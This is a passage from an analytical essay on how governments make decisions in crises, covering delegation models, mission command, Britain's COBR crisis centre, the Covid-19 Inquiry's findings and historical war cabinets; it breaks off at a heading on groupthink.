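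To protect the ambulances, the director had to add an exact instruction about the hill road to the statement of intent, because the official could not have known what the ambulance service was planning. The US Army also varies how much detail it specifies within a single operation. Landing troops by air needs precise timing, while the plan for what they do on the ground needs less detail. In a flood, moving hospital patients may need a timetable even if opening shelters does not.

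### Which questions should go up

Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) gives an economic model of how to divide problems between the levels of an organisation. Frontline staff meet both common and rare problems. Learning to solve a problem takes effort, and that knowledge gets used more often when the problem is common. Frontline staff should therefore learn to solve the common problems and pass only the exceptions up. The people above them specialise in rarer problems and pass up whatever they cannot solve. Most problems are solved at the bottom, so each level needs fewer people than the one below. UK crisis guidance has a similar principle, subsidiarity, under which the lowest appropriate level makes each decision.

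A simplified version shows how much this can add. Suppose each official faces q questions a day and settles a share s of them, and a superior can handle m questions a day. The number of officials she can support is at most

n = m / (q(1 − s)).

If q and m are both ten and officials settle 80% of their questions, each official sends up two a day and the superior can support five officials. If they settle 90%, she can support ten. Planning to use only 80% of her capacity is safer because it leaves her some slack, and it reduces these numbers to four and eight officials. Settling 90% instead of 80% then raises the team's total from 40 questions a day to 80, while the superior still answers eight.

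Training officials to settle the extra 10% takes time, so it has to be done before the crisis. The model also assumes that officials want what their superior wants and recognise when a problem is beyond them. Both assumptions can fail, so real organisations also need limits and checks.

In Garicano's model, when asking becomes easier, it makes sense for frontline staff to learn less and ask more. Better communications therefore move decisions up the hierarchy. German officers debated this between the world wars, and some thought radio had reduced the need for independence. Marco Sigg, cited in the Australian article, studied three German divisions in the Second World War and found little mission command at the lower levels. He attributes this partly to better communications and partly to commanders who led from the front.

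Drones have made it more tempting for senior commanders to direct small units themselves. The Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem* describes how a brigade commander with live video can watch events that once only a platoon or company commander would have seen, and can send instructions almost instantly. But the video may not show that the company's leader has not slept for two days. The article compares this with Aleksandr Svechin's experience commanding a Russian regiment in 1915. His superiors ordered him to stay forward, but the order reached him hours after he had begun to withdraw, and they reprimanded him for not following it. His division commander privately approved of the withdrawal. Headquarters had written the reprimand largely to protect itself in a dispute with another formation.

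Asking a superior therefore has a drawback besides delay, because even one who answers within a minute may understand the situation less well than the caller. Technology can also help subordinates, and *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026) treats the new systems of 1989 to 1993 as both aids and obstacles to mission command. But technology can overload subordinates too. The Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat* warns that the US Army's new tools leave the hardest analysis and decisions to company commanders, who have the least capacity to spare.

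*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes a writer who predicted in the 1990s that mission command would end with the last company command that was not digital. The war in Ukraine, fought with drones and digital networks, has not confirmed this prediction. Bolton and Nagl argue in *Innovation and Adaptation* that every year of the war has reinforced the principles of mission command, whether armies followed or neglected them. In ArmyInform's *A Commander does not need a detailed order* (2025), the chief sergeant of Ukraine's armed forces explains that circumstances change faster than orders can travel. These are judgements by soldiers and military scholars, and they do not measure how much mission command helps.

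### A rule for delegating

A superior can decide whether to delegate one type of decision by comparing two costs. Delegate when

cost of waiting per hour × hours of waiting > added risk of error × cost of an error.

Suppose a decision would wait six hours for the superior, and each hour of delay costs £0.5 million, so waiting costs £3 million. If the official is 10 percentage points more likely than the superior to make an error that costs £20 million, delegating costs £2 million on average, so the superior should delegate. If the error would cost £40 million, delegating costs £4 million on average, and the superior should keep the decision.

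| Case | Cost of waiting | Expected cost of extra errors | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour wait, error costs 20 | 3 | 2 | Delegate |
| Six-hour wait, error costs 40 | 3 | 4 | Keep |
| Ten-hour wait, error costs 40 | 5 | 4 | Delegate |
| Six-hour wait, error would cost 40 but reversing it early limits the cost to 10 | 3 | 1 | Delegate |

Irreversible decisions should usually stay higher up, for the reason given in the last row. If an official wrongly closes a road, someone can reopen it in an hour, but if she wrongly orders farmers to slaughter their herds, the loss is permanent. It often helps to split such a decision, so that the official may quarantine a herd at once while the minister decides whether to slaughter it.

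But waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If people will drown within the hour, the official should act, even though some errors would be permanent. The rule therefore does not require officials to refer every irreversible decision to senior leaders.

Nobody will know these numbers exactly, and the added risk is the hardest to estimate. Delegating may even reduce errors as well as save time, because the official on the spot sometimes knows more than the minister. Rough estimates are still useful when one side of the comparison is several times larger than the other.

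The rule also leaves out the delay that each question causes to others. In the earlier queueing model, with a arrivals a day and a capacity of m, the average number of decisions in the system is a / (m − a). One more question adds a total delay of

m / (m − a)².

With m = 10 and a = 9.5, that is 40 days. The new question accounts for two of those days, and delays to other people's questions account for the other 38. If eight questions arrive a day instead, the total is 2.5 days. An official who refers a question "to be safe" sees her own wait but not the delay to others, so a minister near her limit should delegate more than the simple rule suggests.

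Ministers also have a personal reason to delegate too little. Under US Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do. Ministers are in a similar position because parliament and the press will hold them to account for an official's mistake, whatever their legal responsibility. Delays often attract less blame because they are harder to trace to one person. Suppose a minister therefore treats every error as twice as harmful as it really is. In the first row of the table, the harm from delegating would then seem to be 4 instead of 2, and she would keep a decision she should delegate.

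Recording the limits in advance gives her some protection, because she can then show that she chose a competent official, set sensible limits and checked the results. Officials need protection too, because they will refer everything upwards if their superiors punish only errors. The German army, by contrast, treated passivity as a worse fault than a wrong action.

### Evidence on results

The best evidence comes from ordinary government purchasing. *The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) describes a field experiment run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, on 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. These officers buy routine goods such as office paper and normally need approval from separate monitors. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive more authority over their purchases, a financial incentive to buy well, both, or neither.

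Giving officials more authority without financial incentives lowered prices by 9% with no loss of quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. The financial incentives had little effect overall and helped only where the monitor did not cause these delays. An official who expects to be paid more for getting a good price cannot get one if the approval arrives months late.

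The monitors existed to prevent waste and corruption, which was also the main defence of the $100,000 approval rule at the US Department of Homeland Security. In Punjab, prior approval seems to have cost more than it saved. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, recommends giving officials more freedom and rigorously auditing their purchases afterwards. The experiment is a limited guide to crises because researchers can compare the prices of office paper but have no similar measure for a decision to evacuate a town. The 9% saving also does not show how much faster officials with more freedom would respond to an emergency.

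Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) compares ratings of more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies and adds eight case studies. Projects did worse as conditions in a country became less predictable, but the decline was smaller in agencies that gave their field staff more freedom. Tight control from headquarters worked well where results were easy to measure and the measure captured the real aim, as in delivering medicines.

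Honig did not assign freedom at random, so agencies with more of it may have differed in other ways, such as staff quality. The agencies also supplied the success ratings themselves. Still, his findings fit the reasoning behind mission command, because local knowledge should be most valuable where headquarters cannot foresee events or measure results.

General Stanley McChrystal commanded a US special operations task force in Iraq. *Team of Teams* (2015), which he co-wrote, describes an increase in its raids from about 18 a month in 2004 to about 300 a month two years later. That is about ten a day, more than one commander could study carefully. McChrystal recalls that subordinates used to wake him to approve strikes and that he rarely had anything to add, so he delegated such decisions. He believes the decisions also got better.

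This is a participant's account of his own success. The task force was also sharing far more intelligence between its teams by then, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from delegation. The number of raids is a poor measure of the quality of decisions, since a raid can hit the wrong house. His account makes it plausible that delegation can help raise the number of decisions many times over, but it is weak evidence of how good those decisions were.

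### Handing decisions over

A ministry that wants to use the method could proceed as follows.

1. Use a decision log to find the types of question that reach the top most often, and apply the rule to each. Start with frequent decisions that are easy to reverse.
2. Write the intent in one paragraph. Add the limits on money and legal powers, and any exact instructions that other teams depend on.
3. Check that the person receiving the decisions has the time, staff and information to make them.
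4. Rehearse with a sudden change of circumstances. Ask the official what she would do, then ask the minister what she would have wanted. If the answers differ, rewrite the intent.
5. Agree how the minister will respond to an honest error within the limits, and keep to it when the first one happens.
6. Review a sample of decisions afterwards, and widen or narrow the limits.

A minister who is reluctant to give up a decision can keep a veto over it instead. The US Army encourages subordinates to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. With this approach, work no longer stops when a message goes unanswered. In the flood example, the official could write at 15:35 that the buses would leave by the hill road at 16:00. The approach is unsuitable for irreversible decisions, because the minister may not read the message in time to object.

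Problems with delegation usually appear first in the log. If officials are still referring as many questions upward after a few weeks, they may not believe that they have the authority to decide, or the limits may be too tight. They may also send messages "for information" and then wait for a reply, which is another sign of trouble. If the minister's office keeps issuing instructions about routes and room bookings, the minister has taken those decisions back, whatever the written order allows. If two teams book the same school for different purposes, the order probably left out an instruction that both needed.

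## Running a standing crisis centre

Even when ministers delegate widely, some decisions in a crisis are beyond any single official's authority. If a flood cuts the power to several hospitals, the ministries for floods, energy and health may all want the same generators, and none of them can overrule the others. A crisis centre settles such disputes quickly and gives everyone the same information.

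Britain's crisis centre, COBR, is named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms in Whitehall. It began as an emergency situation centre after the miners' strike of 1972, according to the Institute for Government's *COBR (COBRA)*. The name now covers meetings of ministers and officials, the temporary staff who support them, and a permanent unit that keeps watch day and night. COBR's ministerial meetings are Cabinet committees, so their decisions bind the whole government, including ministers who argued against them. The Cabinet Office describes how COBR should work in its crisis manual, the Amber Book.

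### Which crises reach the centre

To put subsidiarity into practice, the manual has three tiers of response.

| Tier | Who leads | Typical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Emergency services, councils and NHS bodies | Little disruption beyond the area directly affected |
| Lead government department | The ministry responsible for that type of emergency | Several sectors affected, or one severely, and local responders need central help |
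| COBR | The Cabinet Office | National or cascading effects, beyond what one department can coordinate |

Local responders deal with most emergencies without help from ministers. Above them, each type of emergency has a lead government department. The Treasury, for example, leads on disruption to critical financial services. The lead can change during a crisis. In a serious flood, the environment department runs the response, and the local government ministry takes over for the recovery.

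The thresholds are only a guide, and none is numerical. Heavy interest from the press and parliament also counts towards activating COBR, so a crisis that one department could manage can still reach COBR. The Institute for Government notes that prime ministers sometimes convene COBR to show that they are in control of events. Such a meeting takes up as much of ministers' time as a necessary one.

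The Prime Minister's Office decides whether to activate COBR, on the advice of the Cabinet Office and the lead department. The Cabinet Office can recommend activation without waiting for the department to ask. This helps because a department may be reluctant to admit that it can't handle a crisis alone. When in doubt, the Cabinet Office thinks it is generally better to activate COBR and stand it down later. This seems right when events move within hours, because an afternoon lost to an unnecessary meeting matters less than the deaths that a late one may cause.

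Once COBR is active, one minister leads the response, advised by a senior official called the crisis senior responsible owner. *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* (Markson, 2025) describes this post as new. Its holder can make interim decisions between ministerial meetings. If it is unclear who should hold the post, the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, fills it until someone else is appointed.

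### A day in the centre

COBR's secretariat always has three teams, called cells. The situation cell collects reports from departments, challenges any that look wrong and combines them into one shared account, the Commonly Recognised Information Picture. The policy cell works out what ministers need to decide and records what they agree. The operations cell runs the rosters, rooms and computers, and keeps reports and meetings on schedule.

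The Cabinet Office gives an indicative timetable for the second day onwards. The clock times below assume that staff start at 08:00.

| Hours from start | Time | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 08:00 | Secretariat staff meet |
| 1 | 09:00 | Departments send in their information |
| 2 | 10:00 | The situation cell issues the shared picture |
| 3 | 11:00 | Senior officials meet |
| 5 | 13:00 | Departments send updates |
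| 6 | 14:00 | The situation cell issues a second picture |
| 7 | 15:00 | Ministers meet |

Officials have four hours between the two meetings to collect missing facts, settle whatever does not need a minister and write papers on the rest.

This timetable also determines how long a question waits. Suppose a question has to be in the 13:00 update to reach ministers at 15:00. One that arises just before 13:00 waits two hours, and one that arises just after waits 26 hours, until 15:00 the next day. If questions arise evenly through the day and night, the average wait is 14 hours. A second ministerial meeting, 12 hours after the first, would cut the average to eight hours. Saving six hours may justify a second meeting on the first day of a flood, but probably not in the third week. If a question can't wait, the senior responsible owner can make an interim decision, or the chair can call people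 in at short notice.

Some of COBR's rules are meant to ensure that meetings end in decisions. Everyone who attends should have the authority to commit their department's resources, because otherwise the meeting will only produce more referrals. Each paper should state what ministers have to decide, along with the benefits, disadvantages and risks. The secretariat can refuse a paper that falls short or write its own. Staff often put the agreed actions on a screen during the meeting, and they send them out very soon afterwards.

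### Sending questions back down

The policy cell passes serious issues up to ministers and sends back those that a lower level should solve. The manual has no detailed test for telling them apart, but a cell could work through these questions:

1. Does one department or local body already have the power and the money to decide? If so, return the question to it.
2. Has COBR already agreed a strategy that answers the question? If so, tell the department to apply it.
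3. Do several departments have to agree, and have they tried? If they have not, name a chair and set a deadline.

The crisis cell sends ministers only the questions that others cannot settle. Suppose that during a flood a council asks whether it may open a school as a shelter, the transport ministry asks whether to close a motorway, and the health and energy ministries disagree about who gets the last large generator. The council and the transport ministry already have the authority to decide, so the cell returns their questions to them. It gives health and energy two hours to agree, and ministers decide only if they fail. Each returned question needs a named owner and a deadline, or it may be decided by default.

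Returning questions to officials saves ministers' time only if the officials settle them. In the earlier queueing model, ministers who can handle ten questions a day cannot keep up with 12. If the cell returns four, eight reach ministers and each is answered in half a day on average, including the wait. But if two of the four come back, perhaps because officials lacked the authority or the nerve to decide, ministers face ten a day, which is all they can handle, and the backlog keeps growing. The cell should count the questions that come back and find out why they did.

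### The cost of frequent meetings

People who run emergency operations have complained that COBR meets too often. Andy Hayman, a former assistant commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, warned that operational staff could end up "running around servicing meetings" and achieving nothing. Lord Blair, who had led the force, thought frequent meetings could cause problems, especially if the chair called them on a whim. Charles Clarke, home secretary during the London bombings of July 2005, also warned ministers against using up the energy of key operational staff.

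Other ministers have defended the meetings. George Eustice, a junior environment minister during the floods of 2014, told the Institute for Government that the Christmas break had left local authorities unprepared and that COBR was an effective way to "get things moving". Alan Johnson, another former home secretary, praised officials for starting up the crisis machinery without panicking.

Both views can be right, because a meeting affects people who have been slow to start differently from people who are already working as hard as they can. On Eustice's account, local authorities in 2014 needed a push. After a terrorist attack, the police hardly need ministers to tell them to hurry, so any time they spend on meetings is time away from the response. If a police commander works a 12-hour shift and each meeting takes an hour plus two hours of preparation, two meetings a day use up half the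 shift.

COBR can limit this burden by sending a liaison officer to the people running the response. The Cabinet Office also routes most contact with local responders through one ministry, so responders do not receive the same request from several departments. But it thinks operational staff should sometimes attend in person, because ministers then hear from people with first-hand knowledge. A chair could bring them in for one item and then let them leave. If meetings have changed nothing for several days, it is probably time to hold fewer.

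### Why COBR should close within weeks

COBR should normally run for no longer than three to four weeks. While its staff run a response, they have less time to look for new risks and prepare for them. A long activation also leaves less capacity for a second crisis and ties up senior decision-makers. The Cabinet Office adds that a government without a sustainable structure for a long crisis may fail to meet its longer-term aims.

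The length of each activation strongly affects how often crises overlap. Suppose crises that need COBR start at random, on average λ times a year, and each keeps COBR active for T years. The chance that a new crisis starts while at least one earlier crisis is still running is

1 − e^(−λT).

The table assumes six such crises a year, which is an invented figure.

| Length of each activation | Chance that a new crisis overlaps with an earlier one |
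|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 21% |
| 4 weeks | 37% |
| 12 weeks | 75% |
| 26 weeks | 95% |

Real overlaps are probably more common than this, because one crisis can cause another.

Staffing is another reason to close early. A desk that is open day and night needs 168 hours of work a week, or four people working 42 hours each, before allowing for leave or sickness. Fifteen desks need 60 people, many of whom have left other jobs to be there.

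If two crises overlap, the Cabinet Office consults the lead departments and decides whether to manage them together or separately. One set of meetings and staff can handle both if the same department leads on them or their consequences are closely linked. Unrelated crises get separate structures. Separate staff stop one crisis from crowding out the other among officials, but the Prime Minister may still have to deal with both. The Cabinet Office expects hard choices about priorities and scarce resources but sets no rule for making them. A government could at least decide in advance who would chair meetings on the second crisis.

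### Handing over to longer-term committees

Planning for the handover should begin when COBR opens. The senior responsible owner sets conditions for closing it, such as the response having met its objectives and the crisis being unlikely to flare up again soon. Any new body that will take over should be staffed and in place before COBR closes. This condition is easy to neglect because setting up a new body takes time and everyone is busy with the crisis.

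Most crises then go back to the lead department, sometimes with extra staff. For a crisis that still affects the whole of government, the default is two Cabinet committees. The Prime Minister would normally chair the strategy committee, which sets the direction. A Cabinet Office minister would probably chair the operations committee, which works out how to carry it out. A task force of officials in the Cabinet Office supports both committees, and COBR can meet again if the crisis suddenly gets worse.

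The model of separate committees for strategy and operations comes from the pandemic, when Boris Johnson's government set up COVID-S and COVID-O. It saves the Prime Minister's time because someone else chairs the committee that handles detail. However, the line between strategy and detail is not always clear. Closing pubs is plainly a strategic decision. Whether a pub that serves meals counts as a restaurant looks like a detail, but enough such exceptions can undo the strategy.

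### COBR in the pandemic

In the first months of 2020, COBR was the UK government's main forum for formal decisions about Covid-19. Under the lead department model, the health department led the response, so the health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired the early meetings. But the pandemic also affected schools, borders, employment and policing, and a health secretary has no authority over the ministers responsible for them. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, judged the model "fatally flawed" as a way of responding to the pandemic.

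Hancock told the Inquiry that his department had been doing work that belonged to other departments or to the centre. But Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his evening notes at the time that Hancock was "desperate to own & lead" the response. These accounts could both be true, because a minister can want the lead and still find that it gives him too little power. That is a good reason for someone else to decide when a crisis has become too big for one department. Hallett thinks Johnson should have been chairing COBR by 18 February at the latest, but he didn't begin until early March.

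By then, senior officials doubted that COBR could manage the whole response. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, described concerns that the wrong people were attending meetings, that Number 10 was acting without ministers, and that too many groups were having similar conversations. Johnson first told the Inquiry in writing that the structures had been effective, but at the hearing he called the system "all too diffuse" and wanted more clarity about which meetings were for discussion and which for decisions. The secretariat can easily provide that clarity by putting the purpose of each meeting on its agenda.

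Northern Ireland's crisis hub opened late, even though officials had trained more than 800 civil servants while preparing for a no-deal exit from the European Union. Northern Ireland activated its central crisis arrangements on 16 March 2020, but by the next day only one person had volunteered to operate the hub, and it did not start work until 26 March. Training people is of little use if they are not free or willing to come. A government can agree beforehand with the managers of trained staff whom to release, then test the agreement by calling people in without notice.

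The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* reports that, in the largest decisions, the UK Cabinet was often sidelined and a small group of ministers held authority in Scotland, while the Welsh Cabinet was fully engaged and decided mostly by consensus. The Welsh government still acted slowly. It introduced a two-week "firebreak" 18 days after its advisers called for further restrictions on 5 October 2020. Scotland introduced strict local measures quickly that autumn and avoided a nationwide lockdown. But the UK government, which left its Cabinet out of many decisions, was slow in the same months, so these cases do not show that fewer participants make a government faster.

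The harm the structures did is also hard to estimate. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the first lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cited modelling which estimated that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Poor data and misleading assurances from the health department caused some of the delay. Better committees might have exposed these problems sooner, but nobody can tell how many days that would have saved.

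The arrangements that replaced COBR seem to have worked better. According to the Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report*, the Inquiry acknowledged that the task force and the two committees made decision-making more coherent over time. It also criticised the task force for lacking diverse thinking and being closed to outside voices.

The handover weakened coordination between the UK's four governments. Leaders from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had attended COBR and a set of temporary ministerial groups, but both had stopped meeting by the summer of 2020. The four governments' rules then diverged, which confused some of the public. The Institute for Government agrees with the Inquiry that COBR was unsuited to a long crisis, but regrets that the Inquiry gave so little detail about what should replace it.

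### What the government accepted

The UK Government broadly agreed with the recommendations in its March 2026 reply. Officials have already drafted operating plans for a task force to take over from COBR in a long pandemic. The task force would include liaison officers from the devolved governments, which may prevent a repeat of the gap in 2020. The government also accepted that there should be formal cover for a prime minister who cannot work. In 2020 the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, chaired COBR while Boris Johnson was ill.

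In its first report, the Inquiry asked the government to abolish the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole system. Markson reports that ministers kept the model and gave the Cabinet Office a leading role alongside it. There is a reasonable case for this, because the lead department has the specialists and often the legal powers. But the two bodies could each believe they are in charge, or each leave a problem to the other. Clearly choosing a lead minister at the start would reduce that risk.

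Hallett recommended that pandemic plans expressly provide for the Cabinet's involvement and make the four governments' cabinets the main bodies for longer-term decisions. The UK Government instead left the committee structure to the prime minister of the day. Under the Amber Book, the prime minister also decides when major decisions go to Cabinet, so a future one could sideline the Cabinet again.

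Exercise Pegasus tested parts of the task force, and the government plans to publish the findings in winter 2026. They should give a first indication of whether the new arrangements work in practice.

### A small staff or a large one

The US National Security Council (NSC) filters questions about both general security policy and emergencies all year round. Since 1989 it has had three levels of committee below the president's meetings. Officials from different departments meet first, and whatever they cannot settle goes to a committee of deputies, then to a committee of cabinet secretaries known as principals, and finally to the president. If each level settled 80% of the questions it received, then out of 125 questions, 25 would reach the deputies, five the principals and one the president.

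A central staff has to run these committees, and American governments have disagreed about how large it should be. The National Security Council staff grew over several decades, and in 2016 Congress capped its professional staff at 200. In May 2025 the Trump administration removed many of the staff, while Marco Rubio was both Secretary of State and acting national security adviser.

The case for a small staff is that people at the centre create work for everyone else. If each of them sends departments two requests a day, a staff of 50 sends 100 and a staff of 200 sends 400. A large staff also has time to get involved in details that departments could settle, and departments may then start asking permission. MacNamara's description of an overbearing Number 10 and duplicated conversations shows how this can happen in a crisis.

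A large staff can better check what departments tell it. When the health department gave misleading assurances in early 2020, the centre needed people with the time and knowledge to question them. A small staff also struggles to cover night shifts, manage two crises at once or watch for the next one.

A government can get some of both by keeping few coordinators and more analysts, with surge staff to cover shifts. The Cabinet Office expects departments to maintain pools of trained volunteers for this, though Northern Ireland's experience shows that such a pool can fail when it is needed. The British and American cases don't show how many staff a centre needs, because staff numbers changed along with leaders, rules and events. How the centre works in practice is a better guide. If departments spend more time answering its questions than dealing with the crisis, it is probably too large or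 badly run. If it regularly passes on departments' figures unchecked, it probably has too few analysts.

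## Shrinking the top group into a war cabinet

A crisis centre can send many questions back to lower levels, but the rest still go to ministers. A full cabinet of more than 20 people may struggle to settle them quickly, even when well briefed. Several governments have therefore handed the direction of a war to a war cabinet, a small group of senior ministers with authority over the whole government.

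### How a smaller group decides more

In June 1918 the House of Lords debated Britain's War Cabinet, then 18 months old (Hansard, 1918). Lord Lansdowne, a former minister, said the old Cabinet had met two or three times a week for a couple of hours. If 23 members share two hours equally, each can speak for about five minutes in total. Five members would have 24 minutes each, or could finish early. Lansdowne recalled that an informal inner group came to handle much of the important business.

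Members of a small group have still more time if they do not run ministries. The Spectator (1916) reported that the War Cabinet was based on the principle that nobody can both run a department effectively and direct general policy. A member without a department also has no budget to defend, so he may judge disputes more fairly, but he depends on others for his facts. Lord Salisbury, another critic in the 1918 debate, wanted decisions to be made by ministers "soaked in the work of their Departments".

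The group also needs the authority to make final decisions. Britain had a smaller War Committee before December 1916, but major policy changes still went to the full Cabinet, so ministers could argue the same question twice. Five people cannot do everything that 23 used to do, so committees or individual ministers have to settle the rest.

### Lloyd George's War Cabinet

David Lloyd George became prime minister on 7 December 1916 and held the first meeting of his War Cabinet two days later. It had five members including himself. According to *9 December 1916* (2016), a post on the UK government's history blog, only one of them ran a department.

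The war cabinet replaced a Cabinet that had 23 or 24 members and kept no minutes. The nearest thing to a record was the prime minister's letter to the monarch after each meeting. Lord Curzon, who sat in both cabinets and defended the new one in the Lords, said that ministers sometimes acted on what they thought was a decision, only for their colleagues to repudiate it.

Curzon compared the number of meetings in two periods of equal length.

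| Period (146 days each) | Meetings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July to 8 December 1916 | 41 of the War Committee, 18 of the Cabinet | 59 |
| 9 December 1916 to 3 May 1917 | 126 of the War Cabinet, 6 special Cabinet meetings, 14 of the Imperial War Cabinet | 146 |

The new system held two and a half times as many meetings for about the same amount of regular members' time. If 23 ministers attended each old Cabinet meeting and seven attended each War Committee, the old system used 18 × 23 + 41 × 7 = 701 attendances. The new system, with five members, used 146 × 5 = 730. This leaves out everyone who came for a single item, and the special and imperial meetings were larger. Nobody counted decisions, so these figures measure how often ministers could decide something, not how much or how well they decided.

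Each meeting began with reports on the war and usually turned next to foreign affairs. Members then worked through an agenda with a set time for each subject. Departmental ministers came for the items that concerned them and could bring their experts. In 18 months, 381 people from outside the War Cabinet attended. The group could therefore stay small and still hear from experts, as long as it invited the right people.

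### Hankey's secretariat

Sir Maurice Hankey, a former Royal Marine officer, had been secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, an advisory body that already kept formal minutes. Lloyd George made him secretary to the War Cabinet, where he soon had ten assistants. Their work followed a regular cycle:

1. At the start of each week, they circulated a list of subjects that were ready for a decision.
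2. They collected the papers and arranged for the right ministers and experts to attend.
3. They recorded the discussion and the decision, and sent a typed draft that evening to the ministers who had been present.
4. They corrected the record, printed it a day or two later, and sent each decision to the departments that had to act on it.
5. They followed up. According to The National Archives, Hankey made sure that departments carried out the decisions.

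The new procedures may have mattered more than the smaller size. Curzon blamed the old Cabinet's failure partly on its numbers but "still more" on its lack of businesslike procedure. Both changed in the same week, so comparing meeting counts cannot separate their effects. A government that finds it politically impossible to exclude ministers can still adopt the agenda, minutes and follow-up. Britain itself kept them. *New British Cabinet*, a July 1919 newspaper report on Papers Past, describes plans to retain the secretariat when ordinary Cabinet government returned.

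### Dog biscuits and pheasants

By 1918 critics thought the War Cabinet was doing far too much. Lord Midleton, opening a House of Lords debate, complained that it had ruled on horse racing, beer production, the use of meal in dog biscuits and whether people could shoot pheasants in March. He estimated that members needed three hours a day just to read their papers.

Curzon answered that most questions never reached the full group. It often gave a dispute to one or two of its members in the morning, and they settled it before nightfall. It had also set up 92 temporary committees on subjects such as shipping and food production, and some had become standing committees with the power to decide. An average of 13 subjects a week reached the agenda, and members usually cleared them in two or three days.

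If those figures are right, the War Cabinet had spare capacity and no growing queue. But they do not answer Salisbury's main complaint, which was that ministers had no time to think. A group can clear its list every Wednesday by deciding each item badly. (Curzon could not stay to hear Salisbury make this argument, because he had to leave for a Cabinet meeting.)

Midleton wanted a second cabinet for domestic affairs. Curzon thought nobody could separate domestic affairs from the war. Ships carried both troops and food. Importing less food meant growing more at home, which required tractors, and tractors required steel that the munitions minister wanted for shells. The government instead created a Home Affairs Committee, which could settle domestic questions and pass the largest ones up to the War Cabinet. This avoided having two bodies of equal rank, but Salisbury noticed that the Home Secretary,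 who would chair the committee, was not in the War Cabinet and would know its views only second-hand.

### Churchill and the Lord President's Committee

In 1940 Winston Churchill's government divided the work more clearly. Clement Attlee explained the plan to the House of Commons on 4 June (Hansard, 1940). Churchill, as prime minister and minister of defence, would run the war with a Defence Committee of the three service ministers, advised by the Chiefs of Staff. Foreign policy would go straight to the War Cabinet. Five committees would handle production, the economy, food, home policy and civil defence, and a sixth, under Neville Chamberlain as Lord President of the Council, would coordinate them. Chamberlain sat in the War Cabinet, which met Salisbury's objection of 1918.

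Churchill had wanted fewer committees and firmer direction of the economy. *If Necessary for Years, If Necessary Alone*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's war economy, concludes that the first changes, made in June, "hardly fulfilled these hopes". The number and functions of the main committees had barely changed.

The committee became stronger over the next two years. In October 1940 Sir John Anderson replaced Chamberlain, and the home secretary and the ministers of labour and supply joined. According to The National Archives' *War Cabinet and Cabinet*, the committee gained its own economists in 1941 and gradually took over much of the work of three of the five committees. Its members now included the ministers who controlled workers and materials, and its staff could check what departments told it. Both changes probably helped it settle disputes that a purely coordinating body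 would have had to pass on.

History Commons' *Meetings Nos. 1(41)*, a catalogue entry for the minutes, lists 62 meetings in 1941. The committee dealt with the rent of bombed properties, the size of newspapers and aid to the British film industry. Questions like these had reached the War Cabinet in 1918, but most no longer needed to. Britain's pandemic response used a similar division, with separate committees for strategy and operations.

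### Three later cases

The next table compares Lloyd George's group with three later ones.

| Group | Regular members | How many ran departments | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Cabinet, 1916 | 5 | 1 | The group |
| US Executive Committee, 1962 | At least 8 | Several | The president |
| Falklands committee, 1982 | 5 | 3 | The group, for the Cabinet |
| Israeli war cabinet, 2023–24 | 3, plus observers | 1 | The three members, in practice |

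President John F. Kennedy created the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, on 22 October 1962, after the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba. His order, *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (JFK Library, 1962), scheduled daily meetings at 10:00 with Kennedy as chair. Two outsiders, the UN ambassador Adlai Stevenson and the former official John McCloy, attended the sixth meeting on 26 October.

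ExComm advised Kennedy, who made the decisions. On the night of 27 October, the defense secretary recommended calling up 24 air reserve squadrons with 14,000 personnel, and the president approved, according to the Office of the Historian's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962). This arrangement brings a president's main advisers together, but every important decision still passes through one person, so it suits a crisis with a few very large questions better than one with hundreds of medium-sized ones.

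Margaret Thatcher ran the Falklands War of 1982 through a sub-committee of the Cabinet's defence and overseas policy committee, known as OD(SA). Her foreign and defence secretaries were members, so the ministers who would carry out most decisions were present when they were made. It met at least 65 times that year, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Minutes of OD Sub-Committee on South Atlantic and the Falkland Islands*. Most of its business concerned one campaign, so ministers with departments could probably manage both jobs for a few months. Lloyd George's principle would be harder to ignore in a war that lasted years and absorbed the whole economy.

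Israel's war cabinet, by contrast, arose from a demand by Benny Gantz, an opposition leader and former army chief who joined the government in October 2023 and wanted a small cabinet to sideline far-right ministers (Goldenberg, 2024, *Israeli officials say Netanyahu has dissolved the War Cabinet after key partner*). Gantz made the key decisions with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Press reports usually counted six members because they included the observers.

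Gantz resigned from Israel's three-person war cabinet on 9 June 2024, complaining that "fateful strategic decisions" were met with "hesitancy and procrastination due to political considerations", according to ABC News' *Netanyahu's top rival left Israel's war Cabinet*. Netanyahu denied that politics drove his wartime decisions. If Gantz was right, limiting the cabinet to three people did not ensure quick decisions, because Netanyahu still needed the votes of the parties it excluded.

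### Groupthink

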